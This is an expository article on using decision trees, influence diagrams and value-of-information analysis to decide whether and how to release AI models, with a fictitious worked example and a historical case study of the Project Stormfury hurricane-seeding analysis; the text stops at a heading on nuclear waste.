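# Formal decision models for releasing AI systems, and how far their advice depends on the way the problem is framed

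## The release decision and how decision analysis represents it

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The analyst lists the available actions, the uncertain events that affect them and the results that matter, assigns probabilities to the events and values to the results, and calculates which action does best on average. Analysts have applied these methods to oil drilling, medical treatment and military planning, and since 2023 they have also applied them to artificial intelligence in a small literature. There, a developer, usually a company, has just trained a new AI model and must decide whether to release it, to whom, when, and after how much testing.

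### The options

A trained model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights, and the release options differ mainly in who controls that file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and reuse. Four options cover most of what a developer has to consider.

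A developer can hold a model back. It can give limited access to selected users, such as vetted researchers and auditors, or through some other controlled channel. It can offer the model to the public through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests) while keeping the weights on machines it controls. Or it can publish the weights.

A developer that offers a model as a public service can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a safeguard for all users at once, or withdraw the model. It loses these controls over a model once it publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such releases as "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them after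 that. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file keeps it. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. Only one skilled team needs to do this, because it can repost the result for everyone else.

There are still good reasons to publish a model. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, researchers can study its internals, and speakers of a language that no company serves can adapt it themselves. Withholding the model means losing these benefits, even if nobody reports the loss.

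A developer can also release a model gradually. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes beta tests and gated access as stages on the way to full release, during which the developer watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its safeguards. Z.AI roughly followed this path with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights last.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks its new model is dangerous with probability 0.1, where "dangerous" means that the model would do serious harm if the public got hold of it. For simplicity, the developer considers only three options: public release, limited access and holding the model back. This is the running example, and its numbers are fictitious. Real numbers are scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' frameworks for managing severe risks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk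 thresholds.

| Option | Payoff if safe (probability 0.9) | Payoff if dangerous (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | +10 | −100 | −1 |
| Limited access | +4 | −10 | 2.6 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the others. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(option) = Σ P(state) × payoff(option, state)

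For limited access this gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. Public release earns 9 on average from the safe cases and loses 10 on average from the dangerous ones, for a total of −1. Limited access has the highest expected value, so that is what the developer should choose, provided that the payoffs already reflect how much it minds taking risks. (A developer that would refuse an even bet between +10 and −10 needs a different scale, on which the loss counts for more.)

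To test how much the advice depends on the guess of 0.1, let p be the probability of danger. Public release is then worth 10 − 110p, limited access is worth 4 − 14p, and holding is worth zero. Public release and limited access are equally good at p = 0.0625, and limited access and holding are equally good at p = 2/7, or about 0.29. Limited access is therefore the best option for any probability of danger between about 6% and 29%. This range is fairly wide, which may seem reassuring.

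Analysts traditionally draw such a problem as a decision tree. The tree branches first into the developer's options, then each option branches into the things that might happen, and every path ends in a payoff. The analyst solves the tree backwards, averaging the payoffs where the outcome is uncertain and taking the best branch where the developer chooses. The running example has three options and two states of the world, so its tree has six paths and is easy to draw. But every further yes-or-no uncertainty doubles the number of paths, and with ten such uncertainties each option has 1,024.

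### Influence diagrams

This growth led to the influence diagram, a graph of a decision problem that has one node for each variable instead of one path for each possible history. Ronald Howard and James Matheson, decision analysts who worked together at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), set out the method in *Influence Diagrams*. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, called the introduction of influence diagrams "a landmark contribution". The paper was a 1981 technical report that was hard to find, and no journal published it until *Decision Analysis* did in 2005.

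Horvitz dates influence diagrams to the late 1970s, but *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, a short note from 2006, puts their first use in 1973, in a study of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. The study used them to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting, because the region had too many possible scenarios for an ordinary decision tree. The analysts wanted smaller trees, and found that experts and policymakers could also read the diagrams. *Software Development for Decision Analysis* (Miller, 1974), a progress report to the Pentagon's research agency, supports the earlier date, since it cites an internal memorandum of October 1974 with "Influence Diagrams" in its title.

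An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a rectangle, stands for a choice the decision maker controls. A chance node, an oval, stands for an uncertain event. A value node, which some authors draw as a diamond and others as a rounded rectangle, stands for what the decision maker is trying to maximise.

An influence diagram also has two kinds of arrow, distinguished by the node they point to. An arrow into a decision node is informational, meaning that the decision maker will know the state of the node at its tail when choosing. An arrow into a chance or value node expresses dependence, meaning that the probabilities or the payoff vary with the node at its tail. A good decision depends on everything in the diagram, including events that nobody will observe in time, so Shachter warns in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* against reading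 the arrows into a decision as a list of what it "depends upon", as newcomers tend to do. The arrows cannot form a loop.

The diagram for the running example has a decision node, Release, a chance node, Dangerous, and a value node, Payoff. Arrows run from Release and Dangerous to Payoff. No arrow runs from Dangerous to Release, because the developer must choose without knowing whether the model is dangerous, and none runs from Release to Dangerous, because releasing the model does not change what it is capable of.

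These gaps matter because a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow. An arrow between two chance nodes means only that one might tell us something about the other, and the numbers may turn out to make no difference. A missing arrow means that, given whatever else the diagram connects them to, neither tells us anything about the other. Shachter gives an example from bidding for contracts. From 1956 the accepted model assumed that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about a contract's value from its competitors' bids. The assumption was hidden in the mathematics, but a diagram would show it by which arrows are present. It was false, because if every bidder is estimating the same oil field, the winner is likely to be the one who overestimated most. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases in the Gulf of Mexico before three analysts found the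 mistake in 1971.

### What information is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. Shachter explains how to calculate it by solving an influence diagram with and without the informational arrow, then subtracting the second result from the first.

Perfect information means learning the true state for certain. Decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who answers one question truthfully. In the running example, this adds an arrow from Dangerous to Release. If the clairvoyant reports that the model is safe, the developer releases it publicly and gets 10; if not, the developer holds it back and gets 0. Before asking, the developer expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. Without the clairvoyant, its best expected value is 2.6, so perfect information is worth 6.4. No test of whether the model is dangerous can be worth more than that, so 6.4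 is a useful ceiling on the testing budget.

Even a clairvoyant could not say in advance whether a model will cause harm, because that depends on whether the developer releases it. Shachter makes the same point about a patient who would like to know whether she will recover before she chooses a treatment. Her treatment affects her recovery, so an arrow from recovery back to the treatment decision would close a loop. According to Miller's progress report, the SRI group met this difficulty in 1974 and concluded that a single uncertain quantity of this sort needs more than one variable. The chance node in the running example therefore represents a property of the model, how it would behave if released to the public, rather than the harm itself.

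Real tests give imperfect information, meaning their results can be wrong. Suppose the developer can run a test that flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. The diagram then has an additional chance node, Test result, with a dependence arrow from Dangerous and an informational arrow to Release.

It helps to imagine 1,000 such models. A hundred are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them and misses 20. Nine hundred are safe, and the test flags 90 of those and clears 810. So it flags 170 in all, of which 80 are dangerous. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum with fractions:

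P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

P(dangerous | clear) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 0.024

Even a flagged model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, because safe models were much more common to begin with. The developer now recalculates the expected value of each option for each result.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Probability of danger given this result | Public release | Limited access | Hold |
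|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.83 | 0.024 | 7.35 | 3.66 | 0 |
| Flagged | 0.17 | 0.47 | −41.8 | −2.59 | 0 |

The best plan is therefore to release publicly if the test result is clear and to hold if it is flagged. Its expected value is 0.83 × 7.35 + 0.17 × 0 = 6.1. This is 3.5 more than the 2.6 available without the test, so the developer should give up at most 3.5, in money or through delay, to run it.

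The test is valuable because it changes what the developer does. A clear result lowers the probability of danger below 6%, where public release becomes best, and a flag raises it above 29%, where holding does. Limited access, the best option without the test, is no longer chosen after either result, because it was a hedge against uncertainty that the test reduces. The remaining gap between 6.1 and the clairvoyant's 9.0 comes from the test's mistakes, with 0.9 due to safe models that the developer needlessly holds back and 2.0 due to dangerous ones that it releases.

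Under the new plan, there is a 2% chance that the developer releases a dangerous model to the public and loses 100, whereas the largest possible loss under the old plan was 10. Better information has raised the average payoff but made the worst case worse. The new plan is the right choice on the stated payoffs, but that conclusion depends a good deal on the figure of −100.

### Numbers, structure and frame

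That figure is a parameter, a value inside the model like the prior probability of 0.1 or the test's 80% detection rate, so anyone who doubts it can change it and rerun the calculation. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, an older conference paper that went online in 2013, divides an influence diagram into a probabilistic component, which contains such numbers, and a structural component, which is the graph. A structural assumption is a feature of the model's form, such as which nodes exist, which arrows connect them, or whether the developer can undo a release. Varying the parameters, as with the band from 6% to 29% above, does not change any structural assumptions.

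Both depend on the frame, which is what the analyst settles before entering any numbers: who decides, the options, the events considered, the outcomes valued, the baseline for measuring them, and the time horizon. Changing the decision maker is enough to change the diagram. In one of Shachter's examples, a patient chooses a treatment after a screening test, so treatment is a decision, drawn as a rectangle. If the decision maker is instead the health service that offers the test, treatment becomes an uncertainty, drawn as an oval, because someone else makes that choice. Similarly, a developer's release is an oval in the diagram of a government considering AI policy.

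In *Decision Structuring Aid*, a report for the US Navy, Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues (1977) called building the model the most time-consuming and difficult part of decision analysis. They thought that military planners' errors probably came more from misunderstanding the situation than from choosing badly given their understanding of it. Their remedy was a computer program that prompted a commander with questions, such as whether any event could cause the loss of more aircraft, to find what the first draft of the model had left out.

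Nobody has yet asked such questions about the running example. A developer could measure the test's error rates, at least roughly, by trying the test on models whose dangers it already knows. The prior probability and the payoffs are judgements, but they are stated openly and can be disputed. The remaining assumptions come from the way the decision diagram was drawn. "Public release" is a single option, although it covers both a service that the developer can switch off and a file that it can never get back. A model is either dangerous or safe. Holding back is worth exactly zero, whatever rival developers do in the meantime. The developer chooses only once, and limited access teaches it nothing that it could use later. None of these assumptions is absurd, and a first model has to leave things out. But the advice to test, and then to release if the result is clear, depends on all of them together,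 so we need to ask which parts of that advice come from evidence and which from the way the diagram was drawn.

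## What the theory of value of information guarantees, and where it stops

The test in the running example was worth 3.5, and no change to the example's numbers could have made it worth less than zero. This follows from the theorem that a single decision maker who maximises expected value within a fixed model never does worse, on average, by getting free information before choosing. Philosophers usually credit the theorem to the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but others had the idea earlier. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces it to Leonard Savage's 1954 book and to two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected article from 1931.

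### Why free information cannot hurt

The proof takes one line. Let e stand for a possible test result and a for an option:

Σ P(e) × max over a of EV(a given e) ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) × EV(a given e)

On the left, the decision maker sees the result and then takes the best option for it. On the right, the decision maker hasn't seen the result, so they must take the same option whatever it is. The left side cannot be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still choose what they would have chosen without it.

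Bradley and Steele (2016) set out the argument as a table in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, and the running example fits the same layout. Each entry below is how much one test result contributes to an option's expected value.

| Option | Clear | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 6.10 | −7.10 | −1.0 |
| Limited access | 3.04 | −0.44 | 2.6 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the developer has to choose a whole row, and the best row total is 2.6. With the test, it can take the best entry in each column, which gives 6.1 + 0 = 6.1. The difference is the 3.5 calculated earlier. It would be zero only if one row had the best entry in both columns.

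The proof relies on several conditions. One is that the information is free, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, take to mean that getting it requires no money or time and causes no missed opportunities. Another is that getting it doesn't change the things on which success depends. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for Abbott, but uses it up by lighting it to make sure that it works. A developer that tested its model by letting strangers copy the weights would make the same mistake, because the test itself would release the model.

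The decision maker must also expect to revise probabilities with Bayes' rule after seeing the result, and then to take the best option. Suppose the developer's managers will insist on public release after the test, whatever it finds. Testing first then has an expected value of −1, and the developer would do better to commit to limited access today.

Ahmed and Salow dispute one further assumption, that people always know exactly what they have learned. They imagine an observer looking at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. She can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she thinks the number is probably even, when it is odd. If the hand is at an even number, she makes the opposite mistake. Offered bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, she would buy the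 losing one every time she looked, and she can work this out before looking. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right account of her evidence. The problem seems less serious for a test with a written pass mark.

### Which observations can have value at all

Good's theorem allows an observation to have zero value, so analysts would like to know in advance which observations are not worth pursuing. Sometimes the graph of the decision problem is enough to identify them. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a procedure for doing this without specifying any probabilities or utilities.

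For each informational arrow, the analyst looks for an open path between the observation and any payoff that the decision can still affect. The decision itself and everything else known when making it count as given. A path is closed if it runs through a given variable, because the observation then adds nothing to what the decision maker knows. But where two arrows on the path meet head to head, the path is closed unless the variable where they meet, or something downstream of it, is given. If every path is closed, the analyst deletes the arrow. One deletion can make another possible, so the analyst repeats the procedure until no more arrows can be deleted. The order of the deletions does not affect the result.

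Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that an observation whose arrow disappears has zero value in every model with that graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for diagrams with several decisions: if the arrow remains, the observation has positive value for some set of numbers. Their proof covers observations of chance events, in diagrams where the best rule for each decision can be found without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed. In the simplest case, a correct guess about a fair coin toss pays 1. Seeing the coin first raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the observation is worth 0.5.

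In the running example, a path runs from Test result back to Dangerous and on to Payoff. The path is open because nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, so the test can have value. If the developer already knew for certain, the path would be closed and the test would have no value.

Even with an open path, an observation can be worthless given the actual numbers. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the graph would be the same, but the probability of danger would be about 18% after a flag and 9% after a clear result. Limited access is the best option at both probabilities, so the developer would ignore the test.

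The procedure also assumes that the graph is correct. Suppose an analyst adds a node for a rival developer's plans but forgets to connect it to anything that affects the payoff. The procedure will then delete any arrow from that node to Release, and the analyst will have a proof, valid only for that graph, that learning the rival's plans is worthless whatever the numbers.

### When other people react

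Good's theorem does not cover situations with rivals, because it concerns one decision maker facing a world that does not respond. The economist Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed how much the value of information can change when other people learn the same thing and act on it.

Everyone in his example has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 units next year (with probability 0.6) or 80. They can trade claims to corn that is delivered only in the good year or only in the bad one. If nobody knows which year is coming, each person's expected utility is 9.537. If one person privately learns which it will be, he sells his claims on the year that will not happen, which only he knows to be worthless, and buys claims on the year that will. His expected utility, averaged over the two things he might learn, rises to 10.21.

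If everyone hears the same news, nobody gains. Prices adjust at once, no one buys the worthless claims, and each person ends up with the corn they started with. Expected utility is still 9.537, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

A public forecast can also do harm. Suppose some people's fields do well in one kind of year and other people's in the other. They could insure each other by trading before the forecast, but once it is out, half of them have nothing to sell. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The result is weaker where people can use the forecast to produce more, for instance by planting a different crop, because that gain has to be set against the lost insurance.

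The theorem still holds, but its condition that looking does not change the world fails here, because each person's success depends on prices and the announcement changes them. A developer that cannot keep its test results secret may be in the same position. For example, news of a clear result might prompt a rival to rush out its own product, which would hurt the developer whatever it then decided. Clear results come up 83% of the time, so a loss of more than about 4.2 each time would outweigh the 3.5 that the test is worth.

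### When the probabilities are themselves in doubt

The theorem also assumes that the decision maker has a single probability for each event. Someone with poor evidence may have only a range of probabilities, and may be averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer options whose probabilities they know. One way to model this is a worst-case rule, under which they choose the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest.

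Bradley and Steele show how this rule can make free information unwelcome. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and is worth taking.

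Now suppose the bettor can find out, free of charge, which urn the coin picked. That urn might hold only black marbles or none, so the probability of black spreads from one half to anything between 0 and 1. Whichever urn it is, the bet's expected value could be as low as −1, so a worst-case bettor turns it down and gets 0. A bettor who foresees this would pay anything up to 1 not to be told. Statisticians call this spreading of probabilities dilation, and *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives an example in which an observation, whatever its result, destroys everything the decision maker knew about the event that matters.

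How much this matters depends on the decision rule and on when the choice is made. A bettor who could commit in advance to betting on black, whichever urn it was, would lose nothing by looking. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) defines the value of information over plans made before the observation. One such plan is to ignore the result, so the value cannot be negative. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only when another clearly beats it. Under that rule, a decision maker is permitted to pay to avoid free evidence but never required to. The problem also does not arise under some kinds of ambiguity. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes one in which a more informative experiment remains more valuable even to someone who judges by the worst case.

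Iskandar also recommends a simpler check, which is to calculate the ordinary value of information for every probability that the evidence allows and report the range. If the developer can say only that the probability of danger is between 5% and 20%, the test in the running example is worth between 2.0 and 4.1. A developer might reasonably call the case for testing robust on this basis, but the check varies only the probability of danger and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

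### When the truth is not on the list

Good used Savage's theory, which Savage meant for what he called small worlds, where the decision maker can list in advance everything that bears on the choice. Real decisions are rarely like this. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision without further evidence or reflection. By that standard, a developer can be unaware of a danger that it would recognise at once if somebody mentioned it.

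A possibility left off the list of states in effect has a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise. The rule only redistributes probability among the listed states, even if they all fit the evidence badly.

Suppose the running example also includes a third kind of model, which behaves well in tests but becomes dangerous once users connect it to other software. These models make up 5% of all models, and all of them are among the 90% that the developer counts as safe. They pass the test as often as safe models do and cause as much harm as dangerous ones.

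The developer knows nothing of this and follows its plan, releasing after a clear result and holding after a flag. It expects 6.1. Its true expected value is

0.765 × 10 − 0.045 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 1.15

where the three terms cover safe, third-kind and dangerous models that pass the test. Without any test, the developer would have chosen limited access, which is really worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 10 = 1.9. The free test has made it worse off. A clear result gave it the confidence to release publicly, and the confidence was misplaced.

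Good's theorem still holds, in a sense, because it compares expected values as the decision maker sees them. A developer that knew about the third kind would stay with limited access after a clear result and hold after a flag. That plan is worth 2.41, so the test would again have a positive value, though only 0.51. But this is little help to a developer that does not know what it has left out. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a limited decision maker's picture of the world is good enough for a particular decision. Checking such conditions thoroughly would require knowing something about what the picture leaves out.

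### The option that scores best

Even if the model includes every possible state, its payoffs are only estimates, and choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased. This happens because an option can rank first either because it is good or because the analyst overestimated it, so choosing the highest estimate favors overestimated options.

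In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the analyst's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for the general case. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best option's overestimate is zero on average, the winner's average overestimate is zero or more.

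The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the original figures to a simulation error. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, although the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. Errors that the options share also reduce the disappointment, since raising every estimate together does not favour any option.

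Good's theorem applies to the estimated model as well as the true one, so a test's estimated value of information can never be negative. If the test is in fact worthless, errors in the payoffs can only raise that estimate.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior judgement of what such options are usually worth, which pulls extreme estimates towards the usual value. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities for this. An oil company can base them on its earlier wells, but a developer releasing a new kind of AI model has much less evidence to use. The remedy also adjusts only the estimates for the options being compared, so it does nothing about an option that nobody thought to include.

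### The running example in two other frames

Two changes to the running example show the effects such omissions can have. Both changes leave the 10% probability of danger and the accuracy of the test the same.

The first change removes limited access as an option, perhaps because the developer cannot vet users or because the analyst did not think of it. Without the test, the developer holds the model back and gets 0. With the test, it still gets 6.1, because its plan never used limited access. The test is therefore worth 6.1 instead of 3.5, and perfect information is worth 9.0 instead of 6.4. Both values rise because the developer does worse without the information, not because the test has improved.

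The second change restores limited access and alters the baseline. So far, the payoffs have counted all the harm that follows a release. Some developers count only the harm that their release adds to what would have happened anyway, which is a marginal baseline. Suppose that nine tenths of each harm would happen anyway, because similar models are already available. The loss from releasing a dangerous model publicly falls from 100 to 10, and the loss under limited access falls from 10 to 1:

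EV(public release) = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

EV(limited access) = 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5

Without any test, public release is now the best option, with an expected value of 8. Perfect information would raise that to 9, so it is worth 1.0. The real test is worth 0.18, because it changes the developer's decision only when it flags the model, which happens in 17% of cases. After a flag, the developer switches from public release, then worth 0.59, to limited access, worth about 1.65, for a gain of about 1.06.

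| Version | Best option without the test | After a clear result | After a flag | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Limited access (2.6) | Public release | Hold | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| No limited access | Hold (0) | Public release | Hold | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Marginal baseline | Public release (8) | Public release | Limited access | 1.0 | 0.18 |

The largest value of the test is more than thirty times the smallest. When the probability of danger varied from 5% to 20%, the value stayed between 2.0 and 4.1. If the test cost 1, a developer using either of the first two versions should run it, and a developer using the third should release the model to the public untested.

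Running the test will not show which version is right. In all three, it clears 83% of models and flags 17%, and the share of dangerous models within each group is the same across versions. Even the unsuspected third kind of model left the 83% and 17% unchanged. An analyst can add the baseline to the diagram as another uncertain event, but only after thinking to doubt it. Because the value of information is always relative to a frame, the calculation can rank the questions already in the diagram but cannot by itself show that the diagram is wrong.

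## Past uses in high-stakes decisions

The running example uses fictitious numbers, so nobody can check its advice against events. But decision analysts have advised the US government on similar real choices, where officials had to decide whether to go ahead with something that might cause serious harm, wait, or learn more first. Three well-documented cases concern hurricanes, nuclear waste and bioterrorism.

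### Seeding hurricanes

From 1962 to 1983, the US government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. The aircraft targeted the cloud just outside the eyewall, the ring of violent storms around the eye. According to NOAA, the US weather agency, the scientists expected this cloud to grow and compete with the eyewall, causing the eyewall to re-form further out. The strongest winds would then slow down, as a spinning skater does when she extends her arms. Damage rises steeply with wind speed, so even a 10% reduction in wind speed would have been worthwhile.

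In August 1969, Project STORMFURY experimentally seeded Hurricane Debbie far out at sea on two days, and the storm's peak winds fell by 31% and 15% (U.S. Navy and NOAA, 1970). Under its rules, the project could seed a storm only if the storm had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated area in the next 18 hours (U.S. Navy and NOAA, *Project STORMFURY Annual Report 1970*, 1971). After Debbie, the government had to decide whether to relax this rule and seed hurricanes that were about to hit the coast.

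Howard and Matheson, who later wrote *Influence Diagrams*, analysed whether to seed hurricanes with Warner North at SRI. They briefed NOAA and the project's advisory panel in January 1971 and published *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* in *Science* the following year. Their basic model has one decision (seed or don't seed), one uncertain event (how the peak wind changes in the 12 hours before landfall) and one payoff (property damage, plus $250,000 for seeding). They considered a storm that would do $100 million of damage if its winds stayed the same.

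The probabilities for a seeded storm combined three hypotheses: that seeding weakens storms by 15% on average (given a 49% probability), that it has no effect (49%), and that it strengthens them (2%).

| Change in peak wind | Typical damage ($ million) | Probability without seeding | Probability with seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by more than 25% | 335.8 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| Rises by 10% to 25% | 191.1 | 0.206 | 0.143 |
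| Changes by less than 10% | 100.0 | 0.480 | 0.392 |
| Falls by 10% to 25% | 46.7 | 0.206 | 0.255 |
| Falls by more than 25% | 16.3 | 0.054 | 0.172 |

Multiplying each damage figure by its probability gives an expected loss of $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it. Seeding therefore lowers the expected loss by about $22 million. It also makes the worst outcomes less likely, although a seeded storm still has an 18% chance of getting at least 10% stronger.

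That 18% worried the analysts, because the public would blame the government if a seeded storm got worse, even if it would have got worse anyway. They therefore added a "government responsibility" cost, equal to 50% of the damage if the winds rose by more than 25%, 30% if they rose by 10% to 25%, and 5% if they hardly changed. This raises the expected loss with seeding to about $111 million. Seeding is still the better option, but only by about $5 million. The advice would reverse if the responsibility cost were about a third higher, or if the probability that seeding works were lowered from 49% to 40%.

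The responsibility cost has an even larger effect on the value of information. On the article's figures, knowing for certain which of the three hypotheses is true would be worth about $13.6 million for a single storm, but only about $1.2 million if we remove the responsibility cost. Without that cost, seeding a storm that does not respond wastes just $250,000, so there is little reason to find out first. With it, the government also takes the blame for whatever the storm does naturally, which costs it about $23 million on average.

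The responsibility cost also affects the value of a single experiment, in which scientists seed one storm at sea and see which row of the table it falls into. The experiment is worth about $3 million towards the next decision if that cost is included, and nothing if it is left out, because the government should then seed the next storm whatever the result. The case for a trial before the next storm therefore depended at least as much on a judgement about blame as on anything about hurricanes.

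Howard, Matheson and North concluded that seeding was the better choice on the available information and that further experiments were worth paying for. They pointed out that officials could not avoid responsibility by doing nothing, because continuing to forbid seeding was also a decision. *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (Klima, Morgan and colleagues, 2011) cites the earlier article's warning that seeding would place a "great responsibility" on policymakers.

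*Science* printed letters about the article in 1973 from Bernard Power, Robert Kates and Hilding Sundqvist, with replies from the analysts. The statistician Frederick Mosteller later reprinted the whole exchange in a book he edited with William Fairley. In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, Mosteller described these materials as still far from the substantial cost-benefit analysis needed to allocate research money. He wanted such an analysis to cover, among other things, losses in one region that offset gains in another, and the cost of the resulting lawsuits.

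Others had already pointed out effects that a model based on peak wind could easily miss. Stormfury's advisory panel reported in 1970 that in computer simulations seeding reduced the maximum wind by about 10% but increased the total energy of the winds by about 20%. The panel warned that this could significantly raise the storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. *Hurricane Modification*, an article in *Resources* written after the project's 1971 season, added that parts of the United States depend on hurricanes for rain. It also suggested that people who felt protected would build more houses on dangerous coasts, as they had on flood plains after the government built dams, so damage might not fall at all.

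The government never adopted seeding as a defence against hurricanes. The last hurricane Stormfury seeded was Ginger, in 1971, before the article appeared. Few suitable storms came along in the next few years, and NOAA was also waiting for new aircraft.

### What later research did to the advice

In 1985 Hugh Willoughby and three colleagues at NOAA's Hurricane Research Division reviewed the whole project and found two problems, which NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarises. Silver iodide works by freezing supercooled water (water that is still liquid below its freezing point), but hurricanes contain little of it and already have plenty of ice. Intense hurricanes also often replace their eyewalls naturally, which weakens their winds, so researchers could easily have mistaken a natural change for the effect of seeding.

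The analysts did consider that seeding might do nothing, and thought this about as likely as that it worked. Their mistake was in how they interpreted the evidence from Debbie. They assumed that changes in an unseeded storm's winds over 12 hours follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.6%. On that assumption, Debbie's falls of 31% and 15% are more than five times as likely if seeding works as if it has no effect. Their final probability that seeding works was 49%, so Debbie must have raised it from roughly 15%.

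If intense storms often weaken like this on their own, Debbie was much weaker evidence. If it was no evidence at all, the probability would have stayed at 15%. Seeding would then have been about equal to doing nothing on property damage alone, and worse by more than $20 million per storm once the responsibility cost was included.

The advice to experiment was sounder, though still flawed. Scientists did need to learn more before anyone seeded a hurricane near Miami. But the experiments in the model consisted of seeding more storms and measuring their winds, and the analysis of their results would have relied on the same mistaken assumption. If the winds of one more seeded storm had fallen by over 25%, the probability that seeding works would have risen from 49% to 84% in the model, even if a natural eyewall replacement had caused the drop.

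Observations of unseeded hurricanes settled the matter. Stormfury's managers knew that natural changes could be as large as the ones they hoped to cause, and they planned flights into unseeded storms for comparison. Tribus, a senior official at the Department of Commerce, complained in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* that experimenters flew about half of their missions without seeding just to get randomised results, regardless of the expense. He preferred decision analysis because it takes costs into account. This is reasonable in principle, but the analysis will undervalue comparison flights if it assumes that the natural behaviour of storms is already known.

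Klima and colleagues returned to the subject with a different technique and more options. They imagined a storm 48 hours from Miami, similar to Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. Instead of silver iodide, they considered floating pumps that use the waves to bring up cold water and deprive the storm of heat. They assumed the pumps would work as hoped and asked whether they would be worth the money.

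The study considered 27 possible storms, combining three directions, three speeds of travel and three changes in wind speed, and estimated the damage from each with the government's hurricane model. Deploying the pumps ahead of one storm would cost $400 million to $700 million. The study compared this with strengthening buildings. For example, fitting aluminium shutters to every Florida home without them would cost up to $1.8 billion a year.

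Pumps could reduce the net losses from an intense storm by more than strengthening buildings could. Shutters, however, protect a house in every storm, even if the forecast of its path is wrong. In the most likely version of this storm, shutters on every home in Florida and Georgia prevented slightly more damage than the pumps did. Natural variation between storms had a larger effect than either measure. Klima's later thesis (2012) considered combinations of protections and found that Florida residents had doubts about modifying storms at all. The 1972 model could not have recommended shutters, because its only options were to seed or not to seed.

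### Choosing sites for nuclear waste

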